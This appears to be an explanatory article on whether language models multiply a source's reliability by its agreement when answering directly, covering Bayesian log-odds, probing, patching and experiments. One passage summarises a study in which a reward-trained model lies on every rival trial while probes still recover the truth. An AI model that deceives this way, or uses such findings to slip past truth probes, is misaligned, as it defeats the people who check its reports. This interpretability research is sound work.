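# Do language models combine reliability and agreement into one signed update when asked directly?

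## What is the signed product, and what does the hypothesis claim?

People now ask language models, which are computer programs that predict text one piece at a time, to judge claims based on reports from human witnesses or other programs. To judge well, a model needs to know a report's reliability, which is the probability that the source or piece of evidence is correct, and its agreement, which is +1 if the report supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Bayes' rule, the theorem for how evidence should change a belief, combines the two by multiplication. The belief should move by the signed product, which is the report's weight, set by its reliability, times its agreement.

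According to one hypothesis, language models represent both a source's reliability and whether it agrees with a claim, but do not multiply the two when they answer directly, without writing out any reasoning first. Such a model might represent that a witness is right only 60% of the time and that the witness contradicts the claim, yet lower its belief in the claim as much as it would for a much more reliable witness. Few experiments test the hypothesis in exactly this form. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, and its value depends on how closely those tasks resemble computing the product.

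### One claim and one source

The derivation starts from the odds of a claim, which are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. A claim with a probability of 75% has odds of 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), the likelihood ratio for a positive medical test is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate.

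Suppose a source of reliability r asserts the claim. It does so with probability r if the claim is true and 1 − r if the claim is false, so the likelihood ratio is r/(1 − r). If the source denies the claim instead, the ratio is (1 − r)/r. Both ratios assume that the source is equally reliable on true and false claims, an assumption that fails for a witness who says yes to everything.

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. Since the logarithm of (1 − r)/r is the negative of the logarithm of r/(1 − r), assertion and denial differ only in sign, and one formula covers both, with a for agreement:

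new log-odds = old log-odds + a × log(r/(1 − r))

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an entry in an online reference work, recommends log-odds mainly because they make the strength of evidence easier to grasp. A supporting report from a source of reliability 0.9 always adds 2.20 to the log-odds, which raises a belief of 50% to 90% and a belief of 20% to 69%.

At r = 0.5 the weight is zero, because a source that guesses gives the listener no information. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so support from the source lowers the belief and opposition raises it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) calls this anti-reliability and gives the example of a used-car dealer whose praise of one vehicle counts as evidence for the other.

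With several sources, the signed products add up. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, code each expert's vote as +1 or −1, multiply it by log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the expert's reliability, and take the sign of the sum. No other decision rule makes fewer errors if the experts err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The paper also analyses a simpler weight, r − ½, for experts whose reliability has to be estimated from a few past cases. Four times this weight is roughly the first-order approximation to the logarithm around r = ½. It is close to the exact weight at a reliability of 0.6 (0.40 compared with 0.41) but well below it at 0.9 (1.60 compared with 2.20). A system could therefore compute a signed product without using the Bayesian weight.

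### What a rule without multiplication can do

Two sources, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, can each support or oppose a claim that starts at even odds. An additive rule assigns fixed effects to reliability and agreement and sums them, so neither can change the other's effect. The table compares the four Bayesian updates with those of the additive rule that fits them best by least squares.

| Reliability | Report | Bayesian update | Resulting belief | Best additive update | Resulting belief |
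|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | supports | +2.20 | 90% | +1.30 | 79% |
| 0.9 | opposes | −2.20 | 10% | −1.30 | 21% |
| 0.6 | supports | +0.41 | 60% | +1.30 | 79% |
| 0.6 | opposes | −0.41 | 40% | −1.30 | 21% |

The additive rule fails because each source's effect on the belief averages to zero over support and opposition, so reliability has no effect of its own to add. Agreement has an effect of ±1.30, the average of 2.20 and 0.41. The rule therefore gives 79% for support and 21% for opposition, regardless of the source's reliability.

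The additive rule misses the interaction, the part of a response that no additive rule can explain. Switching from opposition to support raises the Bayesian update by 4.39 for the good source and by 0.81 for the weak one. These increases differ by 3.58, but under any additive rule they would be equal. The additive rule still lands on the correct side of 50% in all four cases, so a model that computes no product could pass a test that scored only yes-or-no answers. The rule also accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the Bayesian updates.

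With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the additive rule no longer works even partially. Support from the good source and opposition from the anti-reliable one both add 2.20, while the other two combinations both subtract 2.20. The effect of agreement now averages to zero as well, so the best additive rule leaves the belief at 50% in every case.

According to Collins and colleagues, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a leading psychological theory of persuasion, treats the quality of an argument and the credibility of its source as separate cues whose effects add. They contrast this with Bayes' rule, whose multiplicative form implies that the cues interact. In their experiments, the weight people gave a message depended on how reliable they thought its source was. People also revised their opinion of the source according to how expected the message was.

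### When the evidence judges the source

Here the claim under judgment is "this is a good source", and agreement means that the source's statement matches some independent evidence. Suppose a good source is right with probability h, a poor one guesses, and the evidence is right with probability q. A good source matches the evidence when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability hq + (1 − h)(1 − q). *Towards Group Learning* (2022) uses the same expression for the rating that a fallible judge gives an expert. A guesser matches the evidence half the time, however good the evidence is. Dividing the first probability by one half, and doing the same for a mismatch, gives

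likelihood ratio = 1 + a(2h − 1)(2q − 1)

Each bracket measures how far a probability is above guessing, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If either bracket is zero, the comparison gives no information about the source. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) discusses a well-known model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann in which the good source never errs and the listener's prior belief serves as the evidence. Setting h = 1 recovers this model for a source that asserts the hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is then twice the listener's prior belief, so an assertion the listener thought unlikely lowers their trust in the source.

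With h = 0.9 and strong evidence (q = 0.9), the product of the brackets is 0.64. A match multiplies the odds of a good source by 1.64 and a mismatch multiplies them by 0.36, so a 50% belief that the source is good becomes 62% after a match or 26% after a mismatch. With weak evidence (q = 0.6), the product is 0.16, the multipliers are 1.16 and 0.84, and the same belief becomes 54% or 46%.

In log-odds, strong evidence gives an update of +0.49 for a match and −1.02 for a mismatch, while weak evidence gives +0.15 and −0.17. The update is close to a symmetric signed product when the brackets are small and departs from it as they grow. The asymmetry arises because the poor source is a guesser. A guesser matches the evidence half the time, so a match is only modest proof of quality, but a good source seldom contradicts strong evidence, so a mismatch shifts the log-odds more. If the poor source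 were instead right with probability 1 − h, the update for strong evidence would be symmetric, at ±1.52. With a guesser, the average over match and mismatch is −0.26 for strong evidence and −0.01 for weak. A model that judges sources correctly will therefore show some effect of the evidence's reliability alone, as well as the interaction.

### Inside a language model

A model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Three of the open models that *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares have 7 or 8 billion adjustable parameters each, and each of their hidden states holds about 4,000 numbers. Researchers can record any of these numbers, replace them and rerun the model, which psychologists cannot do with people.

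The model computes through a stack of layers, 32 in some of those models. Each layer revises the hidden state of every token and can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next word, a step called the readout. If a prompt gives a witness's track record in one sentence, the testimony in another and the question at the end, information from both sentences has to reach the final token, and the multiplication has to happen somewhere along the way.

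To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a quantity such as reliability from the recorded numbers. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) separates what a probe can find in the hidden state from what the model's own readout expresses. It tests the readout by holding the hidden state fixed and decoding it with the readout from another stage of training. A successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the model computed it. Laubrock's probes could tell human from machine-written texts, but so could classifiers that only counted words. Most probes are also linear, which means they compute a weighted sum. If a hidden state held reliability along one direction, agreement along another and nothing else, no weighted sum could yield their product, for the same reason that the additive rule failed above.

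To study direct answers, researchers usually read the probabilities of the possible next words instead of the generated text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, take the log-odds of YES against NO and compare changes in this score with the exact Bayesian changes. Laubrock uses a similar score and, for models whose format opens a section for reasoning, closes that section empty. This matters because reasoning changes the task. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports that when models reason before answering, they write out the counts of the evidence and then take their estimate from that text. A model can then combine reliability and agreement step by step in its text, even if its hidden states never combine them in a single pass.

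### The hypothesis and its four rivals

The hypothesis is that the model's hidden states carry reliability and agreement, but the model does not multiply them before answering directly. It predicts that probes will recover each ingredient but not the product at the final token. The answers may respond to reliability and to agreement, but the difference between differences should be close to zero. In the two-by-two example, the model would give much the same answer for both sources. Four other explanations could account for some or all of these poor answers.

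A model that can multiply the factors may still fail because it lacks one of them or loses it before the final token. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models how far to trust a person who reported the colour of a chip from an urn. The models treated the report as worthless, in effect giving it a reliability of 0.5, in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the reporter and in 77% when it described a Black elementary-school boy. Those models explained their ratings in writing, so the result does not concern direct answers, but it shows how an error in one factor can look like a failure to combine them. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tests for the two problems separately. It includes questions about how often each source has been right, and a separate test of which source a model follows when one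 with seven correct reports out of eight contradicts one with four out of eight. If a factor is missing, the model should fail the questions about past records, and probes for that factor should either fail or succeed only at earlier tokens.

The model may also compute the product but misread it when answering. A probe should then find the product at the final token even though the answers fail to reflect it or reverse it. Changing the product in the hidden state should still change the answer, perhaps in the wrong direction. Laubrock found a gap of this kind with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes recovered the statements' truth almost perfectly in every model, but several models without assistant training did not use it in their answers. Truth is a single quantity rather than a product of two, so this result shows only that such a gap can occur. *Isolating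 a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that the required answer format can disturb the final hidden state, so a probe that fails there does not prove that the model never formed the judgment.

A third possibility is that the product exists but does not influence the answer. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes something similar in models that choose actions step by step. Probes could identify the better action from the hidden states, even when the route required a detour and simple distance favored the wrong action, but the models did not consistently choose the better one. To distinguish this account from a misreading, researchers can intervene by copying hidden states from one run into another (patching) or adding a chosen vector to them (steering). If the product has no causal role, altering it should not change the answer.

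Finally, the model may combine reliability and agreement in the right way but give them the wrong weights. A model that halved every Bayesian weight would answer 75% and 25% for the source of reliability 0.9, and 55% and 45% for the source of 0.6. These answers are too close to 50%, but their interaction has the right sign and half the right size. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that Qwen and Gemma models' responses to hints did not match the stated accuracy of the source, though it used multiple-choice questions, which need a slightly different formula. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model learns how to weigh evidence for a particular subject, so weights that fit one domain may not fit another.

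Laubrock measured such errors for a stated base rate, which is a prior, not a reliability. Before assistant training, models moved by 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. Afterwards, five of the six moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. If models make similar errors with reliability, their answers should show a clear interaction of the wrong size. A very small interaction would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a model that multiplies weakly or one that hardly multiplies at all.

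## How can one tell whether a model has computed the product?

A researcher can test from a model's answers alone whether it behaves as if it multiplied reliability by agreement. The researcher needs access to the model's hidden states to find out whether it represents the product and uses it to produce the answer.

### The interaction in the answers

Let L(r, a) be the model's log-odds of YES against NO after a report with agreement a from a source of reliability r. For a good source and a weak one, the double difference is

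interaction = [L(good, +1) − L(good, −1)] − [L(weak, +1) − L(weak, −1)]

Each bracket is the gap between support and opposition for one source. The claim's prior log-odds appear in all four terms and cancel, as does any fixed tendency of the model to say YES. For the earlier pair of sources, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the difference between the brackets should be 3.58.

The same calculation on probabilities can produce an interaction where none exists. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds for support and subtracts 1 for opposition, whoever the source is, but subtracts another 4 whenever the prompt mentions the weak source. Starting from even odds, the model reaches 73% after support from the good source and 27% after opposition, a gap of 46 points. For the weak source, it reaches 5% and 1%, a gap of 4 points. The double difference is 42 points, although the gap in log-odds is exactly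 2 for both sources. The same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1, which can also hide a real interaction. The Bayesian updates for the two sources give a double difference of 60 points if the claim starts at 50%, but only 7 points if it starts at 1%.

Log-odds have the opposite weakness, because they magnify tiny changes near 0% and 100%. A drop from 1% to 0.1% is a slightly larger change in log-odds than a rise from 50% to 90%. Claims that start near 50% avoid both problems.

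An interaction can mislead even when the arithmetic is right, as Guan (2026) found with six models in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*. The models read about two forecasters in a fictional village, one who had been right about the river in 18 of 20 weeks and one who had been right in 10. They then rated, from 0 to 100, explanations of village events that one forecaster endorsed. Some explanations named a natural cause and others named spirits. For each kind, Guan measured the effect of the record by subtracting the rating when the worse forecaster endorsed the explanation from the rating when the better one did. In some prompts the better forecaster claimed to read a marked post in the water, and in others to receive word from a river spirit.

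Guan's interaction was the change in the record's effect on spiritual explanations when the spirit replaced the post, minus the same change for natural explanations. It was positive in all six models and more than twice its standard error in three. In GPT-5, the interaction was 15.3 points because the forecaster who credited a spirit lost trust about natural causes, not because the forecaster gained trust about spirits. The record's effect on natural explanations fell from 11.5 points to −4.7, while its effect on spiritual ones fell from 4.3 to 3.4.

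The study also contains a floor effect. Without any account of method, the record moved Qwen3.5-27B's ratings by 18.2 points for natural explanations and 1.9 for spiritual ones, but the model rated spiritual explanations at 0 when nobody endorsed them. Guan then asked it to answer as a resident of a village that takes spirits to be real. Its rating of unendorsed spiritual explanations rose to 26.1, and the record's effect on spiritual explanations rose to 18.4, slightly above the 14.8 for natural ones. In the other four models that had applied the record to natural explanations, the gap between the two kinds of explanation remained when they answered as a villager. Converting the ratings to log-odds did not reveal Qwen's floor, because Guan first had to clip them to between 2% and 98%, which gives every rating below 2 the same value. Log-odds taken directly from the model's next-word probabilities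 avoid this clipping.

Guan's forecasters only endorsed claims, and the models could reason briefly before answering, so the study does not test the signed product. Its lesson still applies to the double difference. A value of 3.58 could come from a model with the two correct gaps, 4.39 and 0.81, or from one that ignores the good source and updates in the wrong direction on the weak one. Researchers therefore need to report all four answers.

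A test also needs more than two levels of reliability, because a model that ignored any source described as poor would show an interaction without weighing anything. Under Bayes' rule, the gap in log-odds between support and opposition grows smoothly, from 0 at a reliability of 0.5 to 0.81 at 0.6, 1.69 at 0.7, 2.77 at 0.8 and 4.39 at 0.9. A model with a cut-off would show a step instead. Below 0.5 the gap should turn negative, and this reversal is the strongest evidence that answers alone can provide. A model that added separate effects of reliability and agreement, then passed the total through an increasing function, could show an interaction even in log-odds. But it could not produce the reversal, because support would push its answer in the same direction for every source.

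### Reading the product with a probe

If the answers show no interaction, a probe can test whether the hidden states contain the product anyway. In the simplest case, sources have a reliability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and the product is negative when either the source is good or the report supports the claim, but not both. This condition is an exclusive-or, which a linear probe could not read from the two features alone.

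Real hidden states hold more. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Linear probes detected with almost perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. Marks saw no reason for the model to track this.

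A probe in such a test has to beat 75% rather than 50%, because detecting whether at least one feature is present requires no interaction and already matches the exclusive-or in three of the four combinations. One commenter on the post tried to repeat the result with product reviews in another model. The probes scored above 90% for each feature but no more than 75% for the exclusive-or, so the effect may not be universal.

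A toy network shows how an exclusive-or can become readable as a by-product. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute, for every pair among 100 inputs, whether both were on. Each neuron multiplied each input by one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, added the results and a constant, and output the total, or zero if the total was negative. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes: class A neurons give both inputs the positive weight, B1 only the first, B2 only the second, and C neither. With a constant of 0.05, and without the noise from the other 98 inputs, the outputs are as follows.

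| Input 1 | Input 2 | A | B1 | B2 | C | Exclusive-or readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the neuron classes:

exclusive-or = (20/3) × B1 + (20/3) × B2 − (40/3) × C

Nobody trained the network to compute the exclusive-or. It becomes readable because the cut-off at zero makes a neuron's response to one input depend on the other. Reading a single input takes weights of magnitude at most 4, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will usually read a single input rather than the exclusive-or. Newgas offers this as one reason ordinary probes still work on new data even though exclusive-ors are readable.

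It is less clear how much of this a network has to learn. Newgas saw a similar pattern of readouts after freezing the first layer at random values. But when Marks shuffled LLaMA-2-13B's weights, probes could still read "Alice" and "not" but no longer exceeded 75% accuracy on their exclusive-or. Another commenter suggested interference. If two features compete for the same parts of the network, the model represents each slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference.

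Finding the product with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model multiplies reliability by agreement. The model might represent the product faintly by accident and never use it. A graded product needs an even stricter baseline. In the two-by-two example, agreement alone explained about two thirds of the variation, so a probe could look successful without reading reliability at all. The relevant test is how well the probe predicts the interaction between reliability and agreement.

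### Controls on the probe

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

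They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with its own hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second kind of probe can also multiply, so it could read reliability and agreement from the hidden state and compute a signed product that the model never computed. A control task for testimony would give a random label to each pairing of a track record with a report. It would detect memorisation but not the accidental exclusive-or, because that is present in the hidden state.

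Testing on new combinations is stricter, but the result depends on what is held out. Suppose a probe trains on three of the four combinations of source (good or bad) and stance (support or opposition). An additive rule fits those three perfectly and gets the fourth wrong. The probe may learn that rule even if the product is present, so its failure would not show that the product is absent. The training data should contain all four combinations, and the test data should use new wordings, names and reliabilities.

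Two different targets can have identical labels throughout a probe's training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so if a probe is trained to read the truth on those trials alone, its training data cannot show which of the two it reads.

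Jayabahu scored the probes by how often they ranked a random 1-trial above a random 0-trial, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. One Gemma-2-9B model had learned through rewards to lie on every rival trial. On those trials, a probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the truth was still recoverable from them. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so adding trials where the truth and the model's answer differ may not explain the whole gain. Because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have read a retained copy of it.

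In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit from a comparison. The prompt gave the lengths of two queues and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". The answer is the exclusive-or of which queue is longer and which way the rule points, so the task is closely related to the signed product. In Gemma-2-9B, this time under an instruction to deceive, a probe's accuracy stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a probe could read the stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model worked the bit out instead of copying it. A probe trained on two of the four prompt templates scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards.

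Testimony experiments confound the product with another variable in two cases. If every source has a reliability above 0.5, the sign of the product always matches agreement, so a probe can't distinguish the two. If every claim starts at even odds, the product also determines the correct answer, so a probe at the final token may only be detecting the word the model is about to produce. Experimenters can fix the first problem by including sources that are wrong more often than right, and the second by varying the priors and changing what the answer letters mean from trial to trial.

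When Jayabahu tested 14 versions of an instruction on Llama-3.1-8B, most of the apparent differences between them came from retraining the probe. Probes trained separately for each version scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe, trained on a reference version and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. An unchanged probe is not always better, since one that had learned the stated bit fell to 0.282 on the inferred bit. It is therefore safest to report results from both kinds of probe when comparing prompts.

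### Copied, mixed or computed?

Even a well-controlled probe may detect the inputs to a calculation instead of its result. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows how easily this happens, using prompts that differ in a single digit. Any difference between the later hidden states of two such prompts must come from that digit. After subtracting what the prompts had in common, a probe could read the digit at the last prompt token with an average accuracy of at least 79% in all four models tested. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, reached 12% to 27%, and at most 52% after 45,000 training questions. A probe can therefore fail to find information that is present. Success is also poor evidence of computation, because irrelevant numbers and colour words left similar traces.

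The paper replaces the single probe with five questions about a candidate value, such as the sum of two digits a and b:

1. Is it more than copies? The test trains one probe on the hidden state and another on nothing but the digits themselves. If the state holds only separate copies of a and b, the first probe cannot beat the second. This is the additive rule again, and a higher score shows that the model has combined the digits in some way.
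2. Does it follow the operation? Twin problems differ only in whether they call for a + b or a − b. After removing the copies, the test asks how much of the remaining variation each candidate explains. The sum should lead in the addition problems and the difference in the subtraction problems.
3. Is it more than mixing? A network that jumbles its inputs makes many combinations readable at once. The paper simulated 420 artificial sets of hidden states with copies and generic mixtures but no computed value, and set the pass mark for the second question above anything they produced.
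4. Does it rank first among all combinations of the inputs? This is a description and does not count towards the verdict.
5. Is it used? The test replaces the value's component of the hidden state with the one from a partner problem, after removing whatever overlaps with the copied digits. The value counts as used if the partner's output appears at least 10 percentage points more often than when the test replaces a random component, and as unused if the gain is reliably below 2 points. Anything between is unclear.

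Shalev Merin checked the tests on cases with a known answer. To complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", a model has to work out the country without writing it. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the country's component at the city's name with another country's changed the answer to that country's capital in 79% of pairs. A simple readout at the last token identified the country at least 92% of the time, but replacing the component there had no effect. The test of the operation did less well, because in small networks it gave a positive result wherever the value was present, whether or not the network used it.

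The main application concerns Kudo and colleagues' claim that models work out sub-answers only while writing a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes an answer. The problems have two steps, such as b = 2 + 3 and a = 1 + b, where b is the sub-answer. The tests on Qwen2.5-7B checked for b before the model began to write.

| Test | With a chain of thought to follow | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
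| Combined beyond copies | yes | yes |
| Follows the operation | unclear | unclear |
| Replace the component for b, without the copies | written b changes in 2% of pairs (unclear) | answer changes in 1% (not used) to 3% (unclear) |
| Replace the whole state at all five tokens between b's equation and the answer position | no test | 0.2–0.3% if both problems have the same answer; 8% if they differ (unclear) |

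The paper concludes that it cannot tell whether a model using a chain of thought already holds b. In the direct-answer condition, the component test had little power because removing the overlap with the copies and the answer left only 35% to 54% of the component for b. The test in the last row is stronger because it replaces everything. In the pairs behind the figure of 0.2–0.3%, the two problems had the same answer but different values of b, so a model that carried b forward would have produced an answer that belonged to neither problem. It almost never did, while replacing one operand's own token produced that answer in 88% to 90% of pairs. The model therefore did not carry b on its own past its equation. The 8% for pairs with different answers could still reflect a weak early trace of the answer itself, most of it at the equals sign just before the answer position.

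In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times, an unwritten sum did follow the operation, but it explained less than 1% of the remaining variation. Replacing it changed the answer in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random component. Whether the model uses the sum remains unresolved.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 69% of these digit-sum problems correctly without writing out any steps, although the tests found no sub-answer carried forward. The operands' tokens kept affecting the answer until about layer 23 of 28, so the model may combine them late and all at once, or look up memorised combinations. Weighing testimony is a different task from adding digits, but there too a model could answer with the correct interaction and never store a separate product. Its answers would therefore show whether it combined reliability and agreement, but it would take internal tests to show how.

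Applying the second question to testimony requires a control version of the problem in which the product should disappear. The original prompt could give the track record of the witness who testifies, while the control gives that of a bystander who says nothing. Both prompts contain a reliability and a report, but only the original calls for their product. If a trace of the product is equally strong in both, it is a by-product of mixing the two inputs.

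### Changing the product inside the model

Patching can show that the product drives the answer if each possible explanation predicts a different result. Suppose the receiving prompt has a prior of 20% and a source with reliability 0.6 that opposes the claim, while the donor prompt has a prior of 50% and a source with reliability 0.9 that supports it. The researcher copies one component from the donor's hidden state into the receiving run.

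| What the patch transfers | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | 14% |
| Reliability only | 3% |
| Agreement only | 27% |
| The product | 69% |
| The donor's finished answer | 90% |

Using prompts with different priors distinguishes the product from a finished answer, because a transferred product still has to combine with the receiving prompt's prior. The percentages are based on Bayesian weights. If a model weights the information differently, the right comparison is its own answer to an ordinary prompt with the same content.

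A result of 69% would still be ambiguous, because a patch that carried reliability and agreement as separate values would produce it too. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher patches reliability and agreement separately at the same layer. If the model has already multiplied them and relies only on the product, these patches should no longer affect the answer, while the product patch should. If the separate patches still affect the answer, the model uses reliability and agreement directly, either instead of the product or as well as it.

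A patch that has no effect is hard to interpret on its own, because the component may be too weak or the model may have stored the value at another token. It needs to be compared with replacing the whole hidden state at that position. If that also changes nothing, the model does not use that position, as with the country at the last token of the capital-city prompts.

Steering tests need similar care. Adding a product vector to every prompt should raise every answer, but so would adding a vector that merely made the model more inclined to say YES. Jayabahu raises this objection to the paper's own steering tests, in which the direction that read the truth better mostly had less effect on behaviour. Steering only one factor of the product is more informative. If the model multiplies reliability by agreement, steering towards higher reliability should raise its belief in the claim when the source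 supports the claim and lower that belief when the source opposes it. If the model adds the two, the same steering would shift both answers equally.

### A design that separates the explanations

An experiment could use one set of testimony prompts to test the hypothesis against all four of its rivals. Reliabilities would range from 0.1 to 0.9, each source would support or oppose the claim, and priors would vary between 20% and 80%. The answer letters would change meaning at random, and the model would answer immediately. In half of the prompts, the track record would belong to a silent bystander. Separate questions would check whether the model can report the source's reliability and what the source said.

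| Explanation | Ingredients at the final token | Support–opposition gap in the answers | Product beyond copies | Patching the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not multiplied (the hypothesis) | both present | the same at every reliability | none, or a by-product | no effect |
| Missing ingredient | one absent | no response to that ingredient | none | no effect |
| Product misread | both present | distorted or reversed | present | changes the answer, perhaps the wrong way |
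| Product without influence | both present | the same at every reliability | present | no effect |
| Wrong weights | both present | grows with reliability, but too much or too little | present, at the wrong scale | right direction, wrong size |

If information about reliability or agreement does not reach the final token, repeating it just before the question should restore the interaction between the two. Repeating it would not help if the model has both pieces of information but does not multiply them.

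With only two sources, very weak multiplication is hard to tell from none. Across the full range of reliabilities, though, a model that gives every report a tenth of its proper weight should still show a gap that grows as reliability rises above 0.5 and reverses sign below 0.5. An additive model's gap is the same at every reliability, and more data would only make the estimate of it more precise.

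The hypothesis is hardest to distinguish from the case where the model computes the product but does not use it. Both predict the same answers and the same failed patches, and an accidental exclusive-or can make the product readable under either. The bystander prompts offer the best chance of separating them. If the product is just as readable when the track record belongs to someone who never testified, the model is mixing its inputs and has not weighed the report. If the product is readable only when the record belongs to the witness, the model has computed it but does not use it.

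## Do direct answers change with reliability and agreement as Bayes' rule requires?

A source that is usually wrong should push a model away from whatever it claims. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, from October 2026, tested for this reversal and the models failed, but they wrote out their reasoning before they answered. Studies of more direct answers mostly use less precise signs of reliability, such as an expert label or the words "someone said", and several find the interaction between reliability and agreement that Bayes' rule predicts.

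### Stated accuracy in multiple-choice questions

The October study tested two small open models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on four-option questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style test. The prompt described an independent predictor that is correct with a stated probability and otherwise picks at random among the three wrong options. It then gave the predictor's answer, for example D.

Having four options changes the Bayesian weight. The predictor names D with probability r if D is correct, and with probability (1 − r)/3 if it is not. The log-odds of D should therefore change by

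log(3r/(1 − r))

This weight is zero at 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, and negative below that. The researchers tried nine accuracies on 200 pairs of a question and a named option, and estimated each probability from at least 200 sampled answers. They chose the named options without regard to correctness. Without a hint, each model picked the named option about 49% of the time.

| Stated accuracy | Bayesian change in log-odds | Qwen | Gemma |
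|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | +2.83 | +1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +4.31 | +1.95 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

As reliability increases from 5% to 95%, the Bayesian weight rises by 5.89. Qwen's shift rises by 1.46, a quarter of that, and Gemma's by 0.40, or 7%. Neither model's shift turns negative. If a predictor is never right, the option it names must be wrong, yet Qwen chose that option after such a hint 79% of the time and Gemma 73%.

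Qwen shifted its answers for a random guesser as a Bayesian would for a predictor that is right 83% of the time. For Gemma, the equivalent accuracy is 62%.

Qwen responds to stated accuracy almost only when it is above chance (25%). As accuracy rises from 25% to 99%, the Bayesian weight rises by 5.69 and Qwen's shift by 1.61. As accuracy falls from 25% to 1%, the weight falls by 3.50, but Qwen's shift rises by 0.13. Only a stated accuracy of 0% lowers Qwen's shift much. Qwen gives more weight to better predictors but does not treat worse-than-chance accuracy as evidence against the named option.

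In a multiple-choice question, an additive rule would produce a flat line. A separate effect of accuracy would raise the scores of all four options equally and leave their probabilities unchanged, so only the fixed effect of being named would remain. Gemma's answers come close to this. Qwen's rise above 25% is a weak interaction, because the effect of being named grows with the predictor's accuracy. The study may understate that rise, since an option that a model already picks in every sample can't be picked more often. This limit can't explain the positive shifts below 25%.

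In two other respects, the models did update as Bayes' rule predicts. In the main experiment, which added a third model, SmolLM3-3B, a one-sentence hint gave the opinion of a professor, a friend or a dog. The average shift in log-odds was about the same whether the model had initially given the option named in the hint a probability of 10% or 90%, and the relative odds of the other three options changed little.

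The models therefore added an amount to the log-odds, as they should, but the amount was wrong for the source. Qwen's log-odds shifted by 3.86 for the professor and 2.40 for the dog, which would be right if their accuracies were 94% and 79%. Gemma's shifted by 3.42 and 2.08. The shift also varied with the question, although under Bayes' rule a source of known accuracy should produce the same shift on every question. Qwen tended to give way to a dog on the same questions on which it gave way to a friend (a correlation of 0.86).

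The fixed pull of a named option may come from training that rewards models for following hints. To test this, the researchers first taught a small network to shift its log-odds by 1 for an informative source and by 0 for a worthless one. They then rewarded it equally for choosing the option that either source named, with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. Afterwards, the network moved clearly towards options named by the worthless source, and further towards those named by the informative one. Qwen's answers also combine a fixed pull with some difference between sources, but the experiment does not show that Qwen or Gemma acquired their pull in this way.

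### Denials, malice and warnings

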